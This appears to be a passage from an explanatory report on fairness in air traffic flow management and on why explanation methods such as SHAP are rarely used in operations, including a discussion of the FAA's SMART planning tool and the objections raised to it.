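Flow managers also influence who waits, because they can delay individual flights by up to 20 minutes to deal with a short peak in traffic. Pierre describes a version for arrivals that is aimed mainly at short-haul flights, either within one control centre's airspace or between two neighbouring centres. An airline that flies mostly domestic routes will have more flights that qualify, even though the procedure doesn't single out any airline.

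According to the trade site OPSGROUP, airlines can mark a flight as "Critical" to improve its chance of priority, though this doesn't guarantee an earlier slot. Records of past delay may therefore partly reflect which airlines have staff monitoring their slots.

### Trading equal treatment for less delay

EUROCONTROL (2026) lists "prioritising first rotation", which means protecting each aircraft's first flight of the day from delay, among the priorities for summer 2026. If an aircraft makes four flights and can recover 5 minutes at each turnaround, a 15-minute delay to the first flight causes delays of 15, 10, 5 and 0 minutes, or 30 in total. The same delay to the last flight causes only 15 minutes. Protecting first flights can therefore reduce total delay, but other flights competing for the same slots may have to wait longer.

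Average departure delay in Europe fell from 17.5 to 14.7 minutes per flight in 2025, and EUROCONTROL credits part of the improvement to better performance in the first wave of departures. It is hard to say how much, because en-route delay fell by 34% that summer, including a 43% drop in delay due to weather (EUROCONTROL, *Special Flash Briefing Summer 2025*, 2025). Network averages also can't show whether some airlines waited longer so that others could leave on time.

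*Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) measures both total delay and how evenly it is spread. An extra optimisation step cut average delay from about 14 minutes per aircraft to 2.5 without increasing overload in any sector. But it also spread delay less evenly across sectors, raising the Gini index from about 0.58 to 0.74. This index is 0 when every sector has the same delay and approaches 1 when one sector has all of it.

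The Gini index can rise even when every sector has less delay. If two sectors' delays fall from 10 and 20 minutes to 1 and 4, for example, the index rises from 0.17 to 0.30. First come, first served scored about 0.71 in the same study, so a rule that is fair to individual flights can still spread delay unevenly across sectors. These figures compare sectors, and comparing airlines would need a separate calculation.

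Another option is a market in which "whoever pays gets smaller delays", as Vazirani (2011) proposed in *A Market for Air Traffic Flow Management*. *An Incentive Compatible, Efficient Market for Air Traffic Flow Management* (2013) applies the idea to landing slots at one airport, with rules under which airlines gain nothing by misreporting what delay costs them. A price would explain a delay simply, but an airline that couldn't afford it might still think the delay unfair. According to the 2013 paper, most proposals for more efficient allocation had never been used, ostensibly because of fairness concerns.

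In *Improved Flexibility and Equity for Airspace Users During Demand-capacity Imbalance*, Pilon, Cook and colleagues introduce a less drastic approach, the User Driven Prioritisation Process, which gives airlines a say in which flights wait, starting with slot swaps. Swapping helps an airline with ten flights in a restriction more than an airline with one, which has no other flight of its own to swap with.

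### When the airline's identity is a legitimate input

EUROCONTROL's climb-rate network uses both the airline and the aircraft's registration as inputs, with good reason. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data with a Physics-Informed Machine Learning Approach* (Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas, 2026) names operators' own procedures, along with the weather, as a dominant source of uncertainty in predicting flight paths. The airline may also indicate an aircraft's likely load.

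Removing the airline from the model's inputs could make the predictions less fair, if fairness means equal accuracy for every airline. Suppose one airline's aircraft climb at 1,600 feet per minute, and other airlines' aircraft of the same type climb at 2,000. If that airline operates 10% of the flights, a model that can't tell the airlines apart might predict the average, 1,960, for all of them. Its error would be 360 feet per minute for the slower airline and 40 for the others.

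An error like this could affect which flights wait, because a wrong climb rate can put a flight in the wrong sector's traffic count. Krastev points out that staff can check whether a calculated flight path is realistic, but 1,960 feet per minute would look normal for any one flight.

Using an airline's identity to decide who waits is much harder to defend than using it to predict climb rates. Radar data can confirm a predicted climb rate, but not whether an airline deserved a 12-minute delay. If an airline has usually waited longer because it rarely asks for better slots, a model trained on past delays might learn to give it longer delays. Two flights that differed only in airline would then get different slots.

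Some cases fall in between. A model might predict which flights will miss their slots so that the software can offer those slots to others. The airline may be a good predictor, but a crew that was ready on time could lose its slot because of its airline's record with other flights. The developer should check whether information about the flight itself, such as the aircraft's current position, predicts the outcome just as well.

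Deleting the airline's name from the data may not prevent a model from using the airline's identity. An aircraft usually flies for one airline for long periods, so its registration, if left in the data, can often reveal the airline.

### How delay can fall on one airline through another input

Suppose a program allots delay to 200 flights, half by airline A and half by airline B. Its developers have removed the airline's identity and all close substitutes such as the registration. The program gives 12 minutes to every flight from airport X and 4 to every flight from airport Y. All the numbers are invented, and the last row shows what the same flights would get under first planned, first served:

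| | Airline A | Airline B |
|---|---|---|
| Flights from airport X | 90 | 10 |
| Flights from airport Y | 10 | 90 |
| Average delay from the program | 11.2 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Average delay in planned order | 8.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

The baseline is 8 minutes, so the airport's SHAP value is +4 for a flight from X and −4 for a flight from Y. If the explainer still lists the airline, the interventional method gives the airline a SHAP value of exactly zero. Changing the airline's name and rerunning the program doesn't change the output either. An auditor who relied on these two checks would find no problem, even though airline A's flights wait more than twice as long on average.

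Grouping the SHAP values by airline shows where the difference comes from. The airport's average SHAP value is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = +3.2 minutes for airline A and −3.2 for airline B. The gap of 6.4 minutes is the whole difference between 11.2 and 4.8. With more inputs, the same calculation divides the gap among them:

difference in average delay = Σ (average SHAP value for A − average SHAP value for B)

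where the sum runs over all the inputs and every SHAP value uses the same baseline. The analyst has to supply the airline for each flight, because the program's own inputs no longer contain it.

The conditional method would show a difference between the airlines if the analyst added the airline as an extra input. Knowing the airline makes one airport more likely, so the method attributes +1.6 minutes to airline A's identity and −1.6 to airline B's. But the difference between these values is only half the real gap, and it would appear whether or not the airports' different delays were justified.

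The program treats both airlines the same at each airport. If airport X has a closed runway, its flights may have to wait longer whoever operates them. But compared with the planned order, the program moves 270 minutes of delay from airline B to airline A without reducing the total of 1,600. If it does this only because past flow managers found it convenient to hold flights at X, airline A has good reason to complain.

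Removing the airport as well might not help, because the aircraft type or departure time could take its place. Removing it might also make the program miss a real capacity shortage. A more direct solution would be to limit how far each airline's share of delay can rise above its share under the existing rule.

### Comparing outcomes and errors by group

To find a gap like this, the analyst needs to keep each flight's airline, airport, aircraft type and region in the test records, even if the model doesn't use them. The test then has four steps:

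1. Compare the average delay and the share of very long delays between groups.
2. Repeat the comparison for similar flights, such as those from the same airport at the same hour.
3. Run the existing slot rule on the same flights and compare each group's delay.
4. Where a group does worse, use SHAP values to find which inputs account for the difference.

The first two comparisons can give different results. In the example, airline A waits 6.4 minutes longer overall, but the gap disappears when the analyst compares flights from the same airport. Reporting only one of these results would hide either the unequal overall burden or the equal delays at each airport.

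For a prediction model, the analyst should compare errors as well as outcomes. In the climb-rate example, the average size of the error is 72 feet per minute (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 360), but the error for one airline is 360. The direction of the errors also matters because overestimates and underestimates may partly cancel out in a traffic count, whereas the model always overestimates this airline's climb rate. For a conflict detection tool, the most important comparison is the share of real conflicts it misses for each aircraft type.

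Small groups can produce large gaps by chance. If individual delays have a standard deviation of 15 minutes and each airline has 100 flights, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 4 minutes between two airlines' average delays. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because one storm can delay dozens of flights on the same day, so the test should cover many days. An analyst who compares 50 airlines with the average should also expect two or three to look unusual at the 5% level, even if the program treats them all alike. The analyst should check those airlines again with new data.

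Statistics can show that a gap is real, but the Network Manager and the airlines would have to agree on how large a gap is acceptable, preferably before anyone knows which airlines the program favours.

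## Why explanation methods are rarely used in operations

Almost all the explanations described so far come from research projects or from developers checking their own models. Controllers, flow managers and airline dispatchers rarely see such explanations in their work. There seems to be no good count of operational systems that include explanations with their outputs, so it is hard to say how rare they are or whether aviation lags behind medicine or finance.

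### What a survey of the research found

The most useful count is of research papers. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and eXplainable AI* (Degas et al., 2022) covers work from 2010 to 2021. Degas and colleagues searched three journals and two conferences and found 778 candidates. They kept 257 after removing duplicates, papers that didn't use AI and papers on other subjects.

The survey describes explainability in these papers as "barely addressed". It names only three that explained their models, or about 1%, though it doesn't give a percentage itself. Those models predicted landing times, take-off times and the risk of incidents. The survey found no explanations in papers on optimising traffic, including resolving conflicts, or on analysing or simulating traffic.

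The 1% figure is out of date, because many of the SHAP studies described in earlier sections came out after 2021. It may also have been too low at the time, since the search left out journals on AI and human factors, which might publish work on explanations. ARTIMATION, the project that tested explanations with controllers, funded the survey, so Degas and colleagues had some interest in finding a gap. A count of papers also doesn't measure what people use at work. About actual use, they say only that AI in air traffic management had not become "fully operational" or benefited its users.

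One recommendation is to provide three kinds of explanation, each building on the one before. Descriptive explanations show why a program produced its output. Predictive ones show what would happen if something changed, and prescriptive ones detect a bad result and suggest how to fix it. In a scenario set in 2030, a controller resolves a conflict by changing an aircraft's level, which makes the aircraft reach its destination at the busiest hour. A descriptive explanation would tell the controller why the flight plan had to change. A predictive one would warn of the congestion, and a prescriptive one would propose changing the aircraft's path instead of its level. SHAP is descriptive, so on this view even a perfect SHAP chart would give the controller only part of what they need.

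### SMART, the FAA's planning tool

The FAA began using an AI-based planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. According to Belmore (2026), in *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*, it combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing. It uses them to forecast where congestion or weather will cause problems and to recommend changes in advance. The FAA says its staff review every recommendation, and that managers at each control facility can accept or decline scheduling suggestions. It plans to extend the system to other parts of the country over several months.

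The FAA's two-page fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The fact sheet says SMART identifies "potential conflicts", which seems to mean clashes between schedules, weather and capacity rather than predicted losses of separation.

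Air Space Intelligence, a start-up, is building SMART. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said at a conference in May that the agency had challenged three companies to use machine learning to manage flight paths. All three built digital twins, or simulated copies, of US airspace (CAPA, *US FAA Administrator*, 2026). The FAA announced the winner on 22 June. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) puts the value of the contract at $875 million, and *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software* (Ryan, 2026) gives its length as 12 years. The contract also covers new flow management software for the FAA's national command centre, so the $875 million isn't the price of SMART alone.

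On the day SMART launched, Don Beyer, the member of Congress whose district includes Washington's National Airport, called for the FAA to suspend it. He said he had learned that controllers were not consulted on its design or trained to use it. He wanted the suspension to last at least until controllers' feedback and independently verified stress tests showed that it was safe. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries by 2 October. Later that month, lawmakers wrote to the FAA asking it to pause SMART in the Washington area. They also wanted details of its safety testing, training and oversight, as Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* reports.

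The chief executives of United, Delta, American and Southwest praised SMART in the FAA's launch announcement, but days earlier airlines still couldn't find out whether they were allowed to opt out, according to a Politico report cited in Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026). *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports that critics said the programme wouldn't solve air traffic control's bigger problems.

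Most of these objections are about testing, training and consultation, and better explanations would not resolve them. For example, a controller could receive a clear reason for every recommendation even if nobody had tested the system in a severe storm.

### What is public about SMART's explanations

The fact sheet lists SMART's inputs and expected benefits but doesn't describe how SMART explains a recommendation. Neither does the FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026). Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, has discussed how the software works on NPR in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026). The staff who use SMART may see more detail on their screens than the FAA's publicity includes.

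The FAA's main public assurance is that people review SMART's recommendations, but how useful their review is depends on what they can see. Suppose SMART recommends that a flight leave at 10:20 instead of 10:00 (the numbers are invented). A manager who sees only the new time can check whether the flight could leave then, but not whether it needs to. If the screen also shows that 46 flights will enter a sector staffed for 42, a manager who knows that another controller starts at 09:30, raising the limit to 48, has good reason to decline the change.

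The explanation also has to be short. If SMART made 600 recommendations a day and each took two minutes to review, the reviews would take 20 hours of staff time.

SHAP could show why a model forecasts 46 flights, but not why a separate optimisation program moved a particular flight. The FAA's two documents don't specify which parts of SMART use machine learning.

### Six possible causes

Researchers and practitioners have several plausible reasons for the lack of explanations in operations. Each would leave a different pattern if it were the main one:

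| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Few learned models are in service | Explanations arrive whenever a learned model does |
| Approval rules are unfinished | Explanations are common in tools that need no safety approval |
| Data are scarce or confidential | Organisations with plenty of data use explanations |
| Controllers have only seconds to read | Explanations are common in planning and rare in live control |
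| Explanation methods suit developers | Developers use them and other staff don't |
| Conventional tools already work | Learned models enter service only where existing tools are weak |

A major reason explanation methods are rarely used in live control is that few machine learning models are in service there. The conflict detection tools in use don't propose clearances, so controllers have no advice from a learned model to question.

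It is less convincing for airlines. Alaska Airlines has used Flyways, an AI-based tool from Air Space Intelligence, since 2021. Flyways suggests routes to dispatchers, who can compare options and test their own. The dispatchers were sceptical at first, but Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations, told Rose that they changed their minds fairly quickly once they saw the results. The article doesn't mention any explanation of why the software suggests a route, although a news story could easily leave that out.

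Alaska Airlines says that Flyways saves roughly a million gallons of fuel a year, which averages less than two gallons per flight at about 1,500 flights a day. Dispatchers were therefore more likely to notice the occasional flight on which the tool found a much better route than to notice the average saving. They could check such a route themselves and see afterwards how the flight went, which may have made a separate explanation seem unnecessary. It is harder for a flow manager to check whether a restriction was needed, because nobody sees the congestion that would have occurred without it.

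EASA is still writing its specifications for AI, which probably slows the adoption of learned models in safety-critical roles. But SMART went into use 91 days after the FAA announced the contract, even though the rules were unfinished. A participant in the project had described it as not focused on "safety critical functions" (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*). If approval were the main obstacle to using explanation methods, they would appear first in planning tools like this one.

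Missing rules could still discourage the use of explanations, because a supplier has little reason to pay for a feature that neither the regulator nor the customer requires. If so, explanations should spread faster in Europe once EASA's specifications apply than in countries without similar requirements.

A shortage of data can delay building a model, but it can't be the reason a working model lacks explanations. Incident data are scarce for researchers, but an organisation that runs a model already has what it needs to compute SHAP values. The FAA has 200 data streams for SMART.

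Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle when the explanation goes to an airline. An explanation such as "Your flight moved because of a new departure at 10:05" could reveal a competitor's plans before they are public. The FAA wants SMART to give airlines and controllers a shared view of the airspace, so it will have to decide how much of each airline's information the others can see. It could avoid some of the problem by reporting only totals, such as the number of flights expected in a sector.

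Lack of time is a good reason to keep SHAP charts off the radar screens of controllers handling live traffic, but explanations don't seem to be common in planning either. SMART's users have plenty of time to read, since they consider changes to schedules and routes hours or days in advance (Ryan 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). FLYING's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* adds that officials hope to predict conditions up to six months ahead. The flow managers in the TAPAS trial, who were planning a day ahead, were willing to do without many explanations.

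The evidence best supports the view that explanation methods are rarely used in operations because they suit developers better than users. The developers of EUROCONTROL's climb-rate network and of the flow-restriction models used explanations themselves, but users would see only the predictions. Controllers who saw SHAP charts in ARTIMATION's trial found them hard to relate to their work.

The methods also suit some tasks better than others. Degas and colleagues reviewed 46 explanation methods from AI research in general and found 27 for prediction but only 11 for optimisation or automation (some methods cover both). A controller or flow manager who receives a recommended action therefore needs a kind of explanation that researchers have worked on less.

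The same pattern could appear if operational staff didn't want explanations. To tell the difference, a developer would have to give them an explanation designed for their work, such as the sector count in the SMART example, and see whether they used it.

For many conflicts, simple arithmetic and a controller's training are enough, so a learned tool would have to be considerably better to be worth approving. The FAA sees more need for new tools in planning. Its contract announcement says that controllers often need numerous screens and spreadsheets to find information on weather and airport capacity, and Rose quotes Bedford calling the system "woefully unorganized". It makes sense that a learned tool entered service in planning first, but this doesn't show whether the tool needs to justify its advice.

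Explanation methods are rarely used in live control and in planning for different reasons. Live control has few learned models to explain, because the existing tools work well enough and new ones are hard to get approved. Learned models are starting to be used in planning, but the available explanation methods are suited to developers' questions, and buyers may consider good results and human review sufficient.

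SMART's gradual expansion would be a good opportunity to test this. The FAA could randomly choose half of the next 20 facilities to receive a short reason with each recommendation, and give the other half only the recommendation. It would record which recommendations managers declined and why. To check whether those decisions were right, analysts could replay each day in a digital twin with and without the recommended change, then compare the delays and the number of overloaded sectors. If managers who were given reasons rejected more of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good, the FAA would have evidence that explanations were worth adding. If the two groups did equally well, it could spend the money on testing and training instead.
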